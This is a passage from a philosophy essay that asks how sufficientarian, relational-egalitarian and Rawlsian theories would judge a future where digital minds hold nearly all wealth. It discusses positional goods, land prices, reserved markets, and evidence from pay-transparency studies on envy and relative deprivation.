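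Nielsen (2017) describes a dilemma in setting the threshold for "enough". If the threshold is low, it is hard to believe that inequalities above it are irrelevant, but if it is high, it is hard to believe that people just below it should come before everyone above. Super-beneficiaries make a high threshold even harder to defend, because one human with a hard-to-treat illness, stuck slightly below it, could delay enormous benefits to trillions of digital minds.

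### Attempts to repair the view

Robert Huseby responds to this kind of problem with two thresholds. In *Sufficiency: Restated and Defended* (2010), the lower one is the meeting of basic needs, and people below it have the most urgent claims. The upper one is contentment with the overall quality of one's life. A human with a secure, ample life therefore has enough if they are content, or have a reasonable chance of being so. Whether they have enough then depends heavily on their psychology. They might fall short because the sight of digital riches made them miserable, or reach the threshold because flattery or drugs kept them cheerful. Axelsen and Nielsen praise Huseby's defence against the charge that sufficientarians permit discrimination, but they think theories based on contentment still seem committed to saying that Temkin's rejected applicant suffers no injustice as long as he stays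 content.

Cholewa also arrives at two thresholds in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, after examining how adding different details to Crisp's story affects our intuitions about it.

Liam Shields keeps the threshold but drops the negative claim that inequalities above it don't matter. On his shift view, our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough, but do not disappear. For example, those reasons may weaken at a different rate as people get better off. Vandamme's *Why not More Equality?* calls this position agnostic about inequalities above the threshold, whereas Frankfurt's is indifferent to them.

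On Shields's view, the comfortable human would still have a claim, though perhaps a weak one. Suppose a gain in well-being counts ten times as much when it goes to the human as when it goes to a much better-off digital mind. If the digital mind gets a thousand times as much well-being from the same resources, its claim is still a hundred times stronger. The human would do better if another kind of reason applied above the threshold, such as a reason to live as equals. The shift view allows such reasons, but a relational egalitarian would have to supply them.

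Axelsen and Nielsen keep the negative claim but make "enough" much harder to reach. They define it as freedom from duress, meaning significant pressure against succeeding in a central area of human life, of a kind that would impede any normal person. The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. Each has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. To show why these areas matter, they imagine Squandaria, where people have superb opportunities to count blades of grass. Their pleasure in counting exactly offsets their poor health, stunted education and lack of respect, so they are as happy as people in a neighbouring country where nobody lacks health, education or respect. Axelsen and Nielsen think the Squandarians still have a claim of justice to better schools, even if that means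 fewer lawns.

Material abundance could put humans in the Squandarians' position. A human with a splendid house and no political freedom would be under duress, however much the house improved their life. Axelsen and Nielsen hold that a person with much less political influence or social status than others has too little of it, whereas a decent level of housing or health is enough whatever others have. Freedom from duress may then require influence and status to be distributed equally or nearly equally.

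This also gives them an answer to Casal. They say the gap she describes between the super-rich and those with just enough looks bad because it brings to mind Rockefellers among the destitute, where the rich also have better health and more political influence. If everyone were free from duress, the difference would only be that one person had a yacht and a mansion and another had a decent apartment. They see no injustice in that. On their view, a human who had the apartment, the vote and the respect of others would have no complaint even if a digital mind had a galaxy instead of a yacht.

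They admit that it may be very difficult to stop wealth from affecting status and influence. If digital minds owned 99.99 percent of everything, it could be nearly impossible. They also anticipate the suspicion that their theory is "merely an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing", and reply that it only looks that way because the present world is so unjust. The suspicion seems about half right, since they remain sufficientarians about wealth but ask for nearly everything Anderson does about rank.

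Axelsen and Nielsen's account would need some work before it covered digital minds. They think people owe each other only what matters in any human life, because everyone can then see why a claim is relevant. A digital mind has never needed housing or medical care. It could still understand why humans do, but the central areas of its own life would be different, and somebody would have to decide what it and humans could demand of each other.

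Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, defends a version of sufficientarianism based on values that can be fully satisfied, such as freedom from hunger. Once people are no longer hungry, more food does not satisfy that value any further. The threshold is the point where a value has been met, which makes it less arbitrary than a number on a scale of welfare. Pleasure does not seem to be satiable, and super-beneficiaries could always have more of it, but a human's claim to be fed, safe or free from contempt would not grow with the digital minds' pleasure. It is less clear whether equal standing is satiable. In one sense it is, because nobody can be more than an equal among equals, but influence over others has no obvious upper limit.

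The most recent full statement of sufficientarianism is Nielsen (2025), a book that defends the "umbel view". On this view, justice is fulfilled if and only if nobody is below the threshold in any of eight spheres of capability, and meeting basic needs has absolute priority for people below it. The book applies the theory to topics including discrimination, universal basic income and extreme wealth. A human with an ample income would still suffer an injustice if they fell short in even one sphere, but if everyone met all eight thresholds, digital minds could justly own the rest of the universe. Casal recommends the book to readers "who remain convinced that sufficiency is not enough".

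### Destroying wealth that humans do not have

Sufficientarians have their own argument against people who value equality for its own sake. Crisp compares a world where everyone is at level 9 with one where half the people are at 99 and half at 100. Such an egalitarian has to say that the first world is better in at least one respect, even though it is far worse for everyone. This argument is closely associated with Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), and Parfit named it the levelling-down objection.

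With super-beneficiaries the numbers can be more dramatic. The ones below are invented.

| | Each human | Each digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are rich and rule over humans | 80 | 8,000 |
| Someone destroys their wealth | 80 | 80 |
| They stay rich but give up their rule | 85 | 7,990 |

Destroying the wealth produces perfect equality but helps no human. Crisp thinks that if a change makes some people worse off, the only thing that can count in its favour is the extent to which it makes others better off. He suspects that our sense of unfairness here grew out of envy, which people then generalised through sympathy with others. He says that his two-year-old daughter and her friends are certainly envious but have no moral notions that he can discern. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and it would not refute egalitarianism even if it were true, because a principle can be sound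 even if it grew out of envy.

Temkin rejects Crisp's restriction in *Egalitarianism defended* (2003). Crisp's reply, *Egalitarianism and compassion* (2003), asks why an ideal should matter to us if it "makes no difference to anyone's life". In an interview with the University of Oxford, he says morality concerns how well people's lives go, not "some abstract relation between people".

The relations Anderson has in mind do make a difference to people's lives, however. Take the plebs again, and suppose there are a hundred of them with one vote each and a hundred aristocrats with two votes each. The plebs have 100 of the 300 votes. If the aristocrats lose their second votes, the plebs are given nothing, but they now have half the votes and are nobody's inferiors. Ending a hierarchy benefits the people at the bottom. So if the digital minds ruled by means of their wealth, the second row of the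 table should put humans at, say, 85 rather than 80.

This reply shows that humans could gain something from the destruction, but it doesn't show that the destruction would be justified. Each human would gain 5 and each digital mind would lose 7,920. In the third row, humans gain just as much and each digital mind loses only 10, so relational egalitarians should prefer it where it is possible. They can ask the digital minds to give up the extra votes and keep the galaxies. Where wealth brings power regardless of the law, the digital minds would have to give up some of their wealth too. But if they used it only for enjoyment, and gained no rank or power over humans, taking it away would be levelling down after all.

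Crisp also limits his restriction to choices that do not affect which people will exist or how many, so it does not cover a decision not to create super-beneficiaries. An egalitarian could favour that decision without making anyone who exists worse off, although a utilitarian would regret the well-being that the super-beneficiaries would have had.

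## Adam Smith's linen shirt and the price of land: goods whose value depends on what others have

Digital minds could make humans worse off by spending their own money, even if they had no wish to rule anybody. Their spending could change what people need to take part in ordinary life, and it could raise the price of things that nobody can make more of. Either effect could push humans below a sufficientarian's threshold.

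Adam Smith gives the classic example in a discussion of taxes in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He counts as "necessaries" both what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people of the lowest rank to go without. He supposes that the Greeks and Romans lived very comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe in his day, a day-labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have taken the lack of one as a sign of terrible conduct. By custom, leather shoes were also a necessary for both sexes in England, for men but not women in Scotland, and for neither in France, where the poorest people could go barefoot without discredit.

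A labourer without a linen shirt could be as warm and well fed as a Roman. Not having one is a problem for him only because the people around him wear them.

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used the shirt to sort out a dispute about poverty in rich countries. The sociologist Peter Townsend had argued that needs are entirely relative. Sen replied that poverty is absolute when we measure it in capabilities, but often relative when we measure it in goods. The labourer needs to avoid shame altogether, whether or not his neighbours avoid it, but how much he must own to do so varies from one society to another.

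Some of Sen's examples have nothing to do with shame. Where most families own cars, the buses may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around. Where most people own freezers, shops may sell food in ways that make it hard to manage without one. These examples seem closer to the case of digital minds than the shirt does, since nobody would think less of a human for not owning a data centre. If digital minds did most of the buying, selling and suing, firms and courts would probably organise themselves around minds that think thousands of times faster than people. A human with a fine house might then need to hire a digital agent to read a contract in time to sign it. Mark Peacock calls people who are well off but lack a social capability of this kind the "affluent poor".

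Sen also limits how far other people's wealth can raise the threshold. He thinks it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day where others can buy two. The second Cadillac matters only if having just one shuts a person out of something. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, imagines how lacking a luxury could do this, in a society so wealthy that people need cashmere shirts and crocodile leather shoes to count as "someone". He also cites a real case, which T. M. Scanlon discusses, of a woman whose designer clothes apparently helped her get welfare payments restored for a neighbour's granddaughter after officials had turned the neighbour away.

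What counts as a decent shirt depends on whom humans live among. If they spend most of their time with other humans, those humans will set the standard, and how wealth is divided among humans will matter more than how much the digital minds have.

### Two meanings of "positional"

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but he never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all unless their quality falls. Hirsch's examples include paintings by Old Masters, land for leisure, leadership jobs and undiscovered tourist destinations. Economic growth can give everyone more shirts but not a quiet beach. When too many people want a positional good, it gets crowded, goes to the highest bidders, or takes longer and longer to qualify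 for. In an auction, whether someone can get it depends on how much money they have compared with the other bidders.

Most philosophers use a different definition. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value depends on the owner's place in its distribution (*Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods*, 2006, which Brighouse introduced in *More on Positional Goods*, 2004). A degree is less useful for getting a job when other applicants have better ones. Brighouse and Swift say something similar about legal representation and political influence, and even about health, since healthy people have an advantage in competing for jobs.

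A house by the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense because there is only so much coast, though the house would be just as pleasant if a neighbour owned ten. Legal help is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense because, even if software made good lawyers plentiful, a litigant with a good lawyer would still lose to one with a much better lawyer. Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's idea is more basic, because people often compete over goods like education to get something in fixed supply, such as an attractive job.

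Digital minds could therefore outbid humans for land. Humans could still buy the same legal help as before, but it could become ineffective if digital minds had better help.

### How much land would humans get?

Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans hold 0.01 percent of an economy a million times the size of today's, which makes them 100 times richer as a group. If humans and digital minds spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans get 0.01 percent of the Earth's land. That is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Northern Ireland. With 10 billion people, each would have 1.5 square metres, less than a single bed takes up.

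They would have so little because the price of land would have risen a million times while their spending on it rose only a hundred times. But digital minds might care much less about land than humans do. If humans hold a share *h* of all wealth, and digital minds spend *r* times as large a fraction of their wealth on land as humans do, the human share of land is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*)

The table sets *h* at 0.01 percent and assumes that humans spend the same fraction on land as today.

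| Fraction digital minds spend on land, compared with humans | Rise in the price of land | Human share of land | Land per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000,000 times | 0.01% | 1.5 m² |
| A hundredth | About 10,000 times | About 1% | About 150 m² |
| A thousandth | About 1,100 times | About 9% | About 1,350 m² |
| A ten-thousandth | About 200 times | About 50% | About 7,500 m² |

Humans have the same amount of money in every row, but whether they can afford enough land to lie down on depends on how much others want land. Even if humans spent ten times as large a share of their wealth on land, they would each have only 15 square metres in the first row, and much less money for everything else.

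It is hard to say which row is the most realistic. Digital minds would want land for solar panels and computers. They might want a lot of it while most of the economy is on Earth, so the danger to humans could be greatest early on. Later, they may have little reason to bid for land in Normandy, because computers don't need air or mild weather and nearly all resources are in space.

The example also leaves out that humans own practically all the land today. A farmer whose field becomes a million times more valuable has no complaint and can refuse to sell. If digital minds and humans each put 1 percent of their wealth into land, all the land on Earth would be worth a hundred times the entire human share, so humans in the first row must already have lost or sold nearly all of it. The people with a complaint would be those who never owned any, including children born after the sale.

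### What both would want, and what only humans would want

Energy is probably the most obvious good that humans and digital minds would both bid for, since digital minds run on it. Its supply can grow, unlike that of land, though not instantly. Public attention is harder to expand, at least when the audience is human, because people have only so many waking hours. A human with something to say could be competing for that attention with billions of digital speakers that never tire.

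Digital minds would have no use for bread, knee operations or shoes, but these could still become expensive. Growing wheat takes land and energy, which digital minds would also want, so the price of bread could rise even if they never bought any. The goods least likely to become expensive in this way are those that only humans want and that people can provide without using much that digital minds want, such as a haircut, a place in a choir or an evening with friends.

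Some economists also expect human company and attention to stay scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas (2026) asks what people will pay for if machines can make most things at very low cost. He starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. People eat at least as much now as then, but spend a smaller share of their income on food. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors come from people wanting different things as they get richer, rather than from changes in relative prices. He expects AI to push spending towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human who provides the good or service. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and tailors.

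Some of this demand comes from wanting what others can't have. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, art prints made by humans gained 44 percent in value when only one copy existed, while those made by AI gained 21 percent, apparently because participants felt that a machine could always make another.

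Imas doesn't claim that workers will keep their present share of income, and he thinks his account fits rich countries better than poor ones. It also assumes that the customers are human. If digital minds owned nearly everything, a human teacher's income would depend on whether those minds wanted human teachers. They might value things for being made by a human, in which case humans could sell something no machine could copy, and humans' share of income could grow. If they had no such interest, humans could still teach, nurse and cook for one another, and the price of a cello lesson would depend mainly on what other humans could pay. But economic growth can never satisfy everyone's wish for exclusive things, because one person's satisfaction depends on others going without.

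People who write about AI also disagree about whether capital will matter more or less once machines replace human labour. One argument that it will matter more is that money would buy results more reliably than it does today. Gifted people are rare and hard to identify, and many of them care about things other than pay, whereas a buyer could copy a gifted AI as often as they liked. People without money could then no longer get ahead by being good at something. The opposing argument is that material wants run out, so someone who owns a whole planet can hardly live better than someone who owns half of one.

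These arguments are compatible if they apply to different goods. Humans with 80 times today's average income would have little use for more clothes or furniture. But relative wealth would matter a lot when buying land or fighting a lawsuit, and humans who had been outbid couldn't catch up by working harder.

### Letting the threshold rise

A sufficientarian can reply most simply by defining "enough" in terms of capabilities, as Sen and Anderson do. Having enough then means being able to house a family, understand a contract or go out in public without shame, and the human share has to rise whenever these become more expensive.

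This could be very costly. Giving every human a modest 100 square metres under the conditions of the table's first row would take about 0.67 percent of the Earth's land, and therefore about 0.67 percent of all wealth. That is 67 times the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and also 67 times what humans would get if there were 100 trillion digital minds and every mind received an equal amount. A sufficientarian could therefore demand more for humans than an egalitarian who wanted equal resources for everyone.

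That result seems acceptable to me only if the capabilities on the list are ones people need. Otherwise, the threshold could rise with every new luxury, and Sen's second Cadillac would count as a necessity. Sen also warns that what people need doesn't follow average income in any simple way. When famine struck the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45, the Dutch did not need less just because everyone around them had become poor. A fixed percentage of all wealth is therefore a poor substitute for checking what humans can do.

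### Sharing positional goods equally

Another reply is to divide only positional goods equally, or nearly so. Cass examines what he calls the convergence thesis, that people who disagree about equality in general can all support near-equality in these goods. A sufficientarian can support it because someone far behind in a competition may not have enough of a chance, however much they have in absolute terms.

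Brighouse and Swift, whom Freiman quotes in *Priority and Position*, argue for this on the grounds that growth can't help people at the bottom when the value of a good depends on rank. Freiman replies that growth sometimes can help them, because letting some people become much better educated may lead to new industries, and so to better jobs for everybody else. Cass adds that a society can weaken the link between having less of a good and doing badly. For example, employers could ignore any qualifications that a job doesn't require. Courts could limit how much either side may file and allow enough time for a human to read it, so that a digital mind's better lawyers would give it less of an advantage.

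Equal shares would work reasonably well for legal help, because a human suing a digital mind only needs a lawyer about as good as the other side's. They would work very badly for land. If 100 trillion digital minds and 10 billion humans each got an equal plot, everyone would have 1.5 square metres, as in the first row of the table. That might be more than a small digital mind needs, but no human could live on it. Equal shares suit goods that people use against one another, but they can leave some people without enough of a good when needs for it differ greatly.

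### Markets that digital minds cannot enter

Land may therefore need a different solution, which is to keep some of it off the common market. If the law reserved 9 percent of the Earth's land for human use, the price of that land would depend only on what humans could pay, and digital minds could become a million times richer without pricing anyone out of it. Humans would get as much land as in the third row, whether or not digital minds had modest tastes.

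The digital minds would lose something, and perhaps a lot if they could turn the same land into far more well-being. Some humans might object too, because a rule that stops a digital mind from buying a human's garden also stops the human from selling it, possibly for enough to live in luxury forever.

Anderson has an answer to a similar objection. She holds that contracts in which people permanently give up their fundamental freedoms are void, because everyone else has a duty to respect a person's equal dignity, and the person can't cancel that duty by agreeing to be a slave. This reason isn't paternalistic, since it doesn't assume that people can't be trusted to know what is good for them. Selling a garden doesn't take away a fundamental freedom, but having nowhere private to live may. She calls homelessness, in which a person has only public places to live, "a condition of profound unfreedom",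 partly because many relationships need protection from other people's scrutiny. Her argument could therefore justify reserving enough land for everyone to have a home, while leaving vineyards and golf courses on the open market.

Reserving land for humans alone also invites the charge of racial privilege that Shulman and Bostrom raised against their own proposals. The law could partly avoid this charge by reserving the land for anyone who needs air, water and room to move about. Few digital minds would qualify, but the law would exclude the rest because they lack those needs, not because of their ancestry.

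### How easily money turns into rank

These replies deal with particular goods, while Anderson judges income gaps more generally, by how easily people can turn money into rank. The stronger the barriers to buying things like influence over elections or the social bases of self-respect, the more income inequality she would accept.

By this test, a larger gap can be less objectionable than a smaller one. In one hypothetical world, digital minds own 99.99 percent of everything but can spend it only on their own enjoyment, and the law gives humans an equal voice in public life. In another, they own just 90 percent but can buy newspapers, judges and seats in parliament. Anderson should prefer the first world, even though digital minds there have 9,999 times as much as humans rather than nine times as much.

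Cass explains why more money couldn't make up for a lower rank. He thinks civic status, or one's rank as a citizen, is entirely a matter of where someone stands in relation to others, like first place in a race. A government can't produce more of it through economic growth, and it can't raise some people's civic rank without lowering that of others. On his account, equal civic status requires that everyone have the same rights and goods, and also that people know everyone has them because they are equals. This is fairly good news for humans, since equal civic status doesn't require much land or energy, and digital minds could grant it without giving up many of their pleasures.

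Super-beneficiaries may not want to spend their money on rank. Cass recalls Smith's account of how the great landowners of Europe lost their power. Once they could buy "trinkets and baubles" through commerce, they spent their fortunes on them and became no more significant than a prosperous tradesman. Super-beneficiaries could buy far more pleasure than baubles gave, so they might lose interest in outranking humans even sooner than the landowners did.

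But digital minds would not need to be very interested in political influence to spend heavily on it. If they owned 99.99 percent of all wealth and spent only a ten-thousandth of it on influence, they would spend about as much as all humans owned. Rules that keep a human billionaire from buying an election might be far too weak to stop them. Anderson's test may allow digital minds to be enormously rich, but only if the barriers between wealth and political power are stronger than any country has yet had to build.

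## Pay disclosure experiments: when does another's wealth make people feel deprived?

Strong laws could keep the wealth of digital minds out of politics and leave every human enough land for a home, but humans might still feel poor compared with the digital minds. Economists have studied this kind of feeling by looking at what happens when people learn what others earn.

### Colleagues and bosses

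In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any state employee. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) used the site for an experiment on three University of California campuses. They emailed a random selection of employees about the site, and a few days later they surveyed everyone about their pay and jobs. Their main sample had 6,411 people, 85 percent of them staff and the rest faculty. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to almost half.

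Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email slightly lowered satisfaction, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median felt no better. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. These averages include many recipients who never looked at the site, so Card and colleagues calculate that the effect on those who did look could be up to 3.6 times as large.

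Learning that colleagues earn more might discourage people, or it might encourage them by suggesting that a raise is possible. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, found both reactions at a large bank in Southeast Asia. They asked 2,060 employees to guess the average salaries of their peers and of certain managers, then gave a random subset accurate information and used the bank's records to track how long people spent in the office afterwards. Employees who raised their estimate of their peers' salaries by 10 percent worked 9.4 percent fewer hours, while those who raised their estimate of a manager's salary by 10 percent worked 1.5 percent more hours.

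Peers' average pay was usually within 16 percent of an employee's own, while managers typically earned between two and seven times as much. Only the smaller gap discouraged employees. Carrier Management (2022), a trade publication for insurers, quotes Perez-Truglia as saying "you don't care" when you learn that your bosses earn "an obscene amount more."

The extra effort seems to have come from hope. Employees who learned that managers a few promotions above them earned more also expected their own salaries to be higher in five years. If they could not aspire to the manager's post, learning about its pay had almost no effect. Humans cannot be promoted to being digital minds, so the wealth of digital minds might neither inspire nor demoralise them. But the bank's employees had other posts to aim for, and Cullen and Perez-Truglia warn that their findings may not apply to people with little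 chance of promotion, such as Lyft drivers. The comparison would also change if humans could one day have their brains scanned and run as software, because they could then attain the digital minds' position.

### Neighbours and strangers

Norwegian tax records were public but inconvenient to consult until 2001, when they became easy to search online. Norwegians could then easily look up the income of anyone in the country. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer people before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

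We can't tell from these figures alone whether poorer Norwegians became less happy or richer ones happier, or whether envy was responsible. Once the records were online, neighbours and acquaintances could look people up and treat them according to their income. Some of the unhappiness may have come from this treatment, which is closer to what relational egalitarians worry about.

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched an American survey that had interviewed about 10,000 people twice to average earnings in each person's area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. The drop in happiness was about as large as that from an equal fall in their own income, and it was greater for people who socialised more with their neighbours.

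The later paper *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) complicates this. Using Gallup survey data from the United States, it finds that people do better when incomes are higher in their own ZIP code but worse when incomes are higher across the wider region. Other people's money can pay for better public services and raise hopes, but it can also raise the cost of living. If rising rents cause part of the harm, that part is the problem of land prices again, and more money or reserved land would help. Card and colleagues also mention in a footnote that Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found no drop in people's happiness when their neighbours won the lottery.

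A lottery win can make someone far richer than their neighbours. Perhaps this causes the neighbours little pain because nobody takes it as a judgement on them, whereas a colleague's higher salary may suggest that the employer thinks the colleague is better. If so, humans might mind the wealth of digital minds little if they attributed it to how those minds are built, and much more if they took it as a judgement on themselves.

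### Whom people compare themselves with

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people judge their abilities and opinions by comparing themselves with others when they have no objective measure. He thought they became less inclined to compare themselves with someone as the difference between them grew. A chess beginner, for example, does not measure their play against a master's. The Californian experiment fits this hypothesis, although Festinger was not writing about money. Of the people at the Los Angeles campus who visited the salary site because of the email, 87 percent looked up colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up the university's high-profile employees.

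The British sociologist W. G. Runciman applied a similar idea to class in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He defined someone as relatively deprived of a thing if they don't have it, see that others do, want it, and think it feasible that they should have it. He surveyed 1,415 people in England and Wales in 1962 and found that manual workers felt much less deprived than the inequality between classes would suggest. For many of them, the reference group (the people they compared themselves with) was other workers rather than the rich.

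A digital mind that owned a galaxy would be a poor match on both accounts, since it would be very unlike a human and few humans would think it feasible to own a galaxy themselves. But it need not be completely outside the comparison. Card and colleagues write a worker's satisfaction as

*S* = *u*(*w*) + *v*(*w* − *m*)

where *w* is the worker's own pay, *m* is the level they compare it with, *u* is what they get from the pay itself, and *v* is how they feel about the difference. The answer for digital minds depends on what goes into *m*.

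A human with 80 times today's average income might know 99 other humans with the same income and one digital mind that is a hundred times richer. If *m* is the mean income of these acquaintances, the digital mind raises it to about 159 times today's average, or about twice the human's own income, but if *m* is the median, it stays at 80 times. Card and colleagues used the median, and they also found that satisfaction followed people's pay rank more closely than the size of the pay gap. A richer digital mind lowers a human's rank by one place however rich it is, so if humans react to digital minds in the same way, the number of digital minds they regard as peers would matter more than how rich those minds are.

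Daily contact could increase that number. Luttmer's result for sociable neighbours suggests that people find it hard to ignore the income of those they often meet, and a digital mind could be a colleague or a friend. Sharing an economy would probably matter too, especially if humans and digital minds applied for the same jobs. According to *Envy, Social Comparison, and Depression on Social Networking Sites*, a review of earlier research, people envy only those who seem similar to them, and only in areas of life that matter to them. A digital mind that won the promotion a human wanted could meet both conditions.

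Experiments with current AI give mixed evidence about this. People do compare themselves with AI. Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people felt more confident in their own creative abilities after seeing jokes, stories or art that they believed came from AI rather than from a human peer, apparently because they saw AI as less capable at creative work. The effect was smaller for factual tasks, where they saw AI as at least their equal.

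But comparison with a machine may hurt less. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* found that people preferred other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. They felt that being replaced by a robot threatened their sense of self less, though it threatened their economic future more. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests the opposite. In its experiments, requested help threatened people's sense of self more when it came from AI than when it came from a human. Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whether it came from AI or a human, which is a bad sign for an arrangement in which digital minds look after humans without being asked.

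Humanlike design could make people even more likely to compare themselves with machines. Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters with their own social media accounts. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Why Virtual Influencers Generate Less Engagement* (2026) summarises eight experiments in which people envied virtual influencers less than human ones and thought they deserved their success less. By contrast, *Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections* describes followers who did compare themselves with the characters because of their humanlike traits. Some were jealous, while others felt scorn, determination or gratitude.

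Less envy does not necessarily mean fewer complaints, because people who think someone's success is undeserved have a reason to resent it even if they don't envy it. Virtual influencers are also not conscious and enjoy nothing, so there is little reason to envy them. A digital mind that enjoyed its holidays and told its coworkers about them would be a much more natural object of envy.

All these studies concern how individuals feel about their own position. Runciman also described fraternalistic deprivation, in which people feel that their whole group is worse off than another, as distinct from egoistic deprivation, in which someone feels worse off than other members of their own group. A human could be the best-paid person on the street, envy no particular digital mind, and still be angry that humans had come to own so little of the world. Experiments in which individuals look up salaries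 would be unlikely to detect that anger. It might also matter more politically, because people who share a grievance as a group can organise around it.

### Rawls on excusable envy

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had to take envy seriously because his theory allows inequalities that benefit the worst off. He describes envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even when it takes nothing away from us. Envious people would be willing to make the better-off lose something, even if they had to give something up themselves. Rawls counts resentment, by contrast, as a moral feeling. People who resent having less must believe that unjust institutions or wrongful conduct gave others more, and they should be prepared to explain why.

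Rawls thinks envy is excusable when a gap is so great that it wounds people's self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. He even says such people can resent being made envious, since their society allowed gaps that were bound to damage their self-esteem.

He lists three conditions that make hostile envy likely. First, people lack confidence in their own worth and in their ability to do anything worthwhile. Second, social life often reminds them of this in painful and humiliating ways. Third, they see no constructive way to improve their position, so the only relief seems to be to make the better-off lose something. Humans outperformed by machines might meet the first condition. They might also meet the third if nothing they did could bring them closer to the digital minds, although the bank's employees seem to have ignored salaries that were out of reach.

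Rawls expects a just society to weaken the second condition, partly because people live much of their lives in separate associations. They compare themselves mainly with others in the same association or in a similar position. This divides society into what he calls "noncomparing groups", and people are less likely to notice and be hurt by the differences between them. Humans could arrange this fairly easily. A village choir or an amateur football league has its own successes and disappointments, which would remain just as absorbing to its members even as digital minds grew richer.

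But Rawls also observes that a caste system divides people into noncomparing groups. If everyone believes that nature or God assigned their place, members of a lower caste may compare themselves only with one another and feel little envy of those above. His just society differs in that its members have the same basic rights, know that they do, and meet as equals in public affairs. He thinks their self-respect rests on this equal citizenship and not on their share of income.

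If humans and digital minds kept to separate circles, they could therefore be living in either kind of society. Humans might be too busy with their own lives to think about digital minds, or they might have learned not to compare themselves with their betters. Measuring their envy would not show which explanation was correct.

### Help, money or an open door

Frankfurt would tell a comfortable human who felt deprived to consider their own needs rather than what the digital minds had. More generally, a sufficientarian can say that such a person needs help with the feeling rather than more resources. The help could be reassurance, better company, or fewer reminders of how digital minds live.

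The pay studies partly support this answer. If rank matters more than the size of the gap, modest redistribution would do little to change how people feel. Suppose there are a trillion digital minds, each with a hundred times as much as a human. Giving humans ten times as large a share would leave each digital mind about ten times richer than each human, so every human would still rank below every digital mind. Their rank wouldn't change until wealth was close to equal.

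Secrecy would be much cheaper. At the time of the Californian experiment, about a third of American companies had contracts that forbade employees to discuss their pay. Card and colleagues point out that employers have a reason to keep pay secret, because disclosure upsets the low-paid without making the well-paid any more satisfied. Digital minds could likewise hide their wealth, perhaps even out of kindness.

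Keeping salaries secret would prevent only the feeling of deprivation, however. Two women at the University of California might earn the same low salary, one because she has just started and the other, after years there, because the head of her department dislikes her accent. Both may feel deprived when they look up their colleagues' salaries, but only the second has been wronged, and that happened before she heard of the website. The experiment's satisfaction score would not separate their reactions, because it averaged satisfaction with pay, satisfaction with the job, and views on whether pay was fair compared with others in the department.

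Offering the second woman counselling for envy would be insulting. Her resentment is a correct judgement about how her department has treated her, and the right response is to change her pay and explain what went wrong. The new employee might reasonably get a kind word and information about when to expect a raise.

If digital minds turned down an applicant merely for being human, much as the employer in Temkin's example turned one down over race or religion, the applicant would be right to resent it. The digital minds should then open the job to humans, and probably apologise.

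So the sufficientarian answer fails when people resent a real insult, but it doesn't follow that humans should get more money. The case for more money is stronger when the size of the human share is itself part of the insult, which depends on the reason for the payment, as with Anderson's imaginary letters. If digital minds had chosen 0.01 percent out of contempt, their apology would be hard to believe unless they also changed the figure.

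Excusable envy is harder to classify, because it can arise without anyone having insulted anyone. Rawls allows that a measure of how well off people are could, if necessary, include self-respect. A gap that destroyed the self-respect of the worst-off would then make them even worse off by his theory's standard. A sufficientarian could also count self-respect among the things everyone needs enough of, but would then have to admit that a gap can be unjust because of its effects on people who have plenty of everything else. They could still insist on first trying to help humans regain their self-respect, and on redistributing only if that proved impossible while the gap remained.

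People can also be content with a rank that is unjust. Runciman saw that the amount of grievance in a society is a poor guide to the amount of injustice, so he used an early version of Rawls's theory to work out which grievances were justified. A grievance was justified if people would not have accepted the inequality before they knew their own position. Sen has similarly argued that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want only what they have a chance of getting, in which case a survey of their satisfaction will miss much of their deprivation.

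Humans who grew up among digital minds might come to believe that equal standing was not feasible for them. On Runciman's definition, people can feel relatively deprived of something only if they think it feasible to have it, so these humans could not feel relatively deprived of equal standing. They might take it for granted that digital minds speak first at meetings and that nobody answers a human's letters, and be content with both.

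## Chess, Go and mathematics: self-respect among people outperformed by machines

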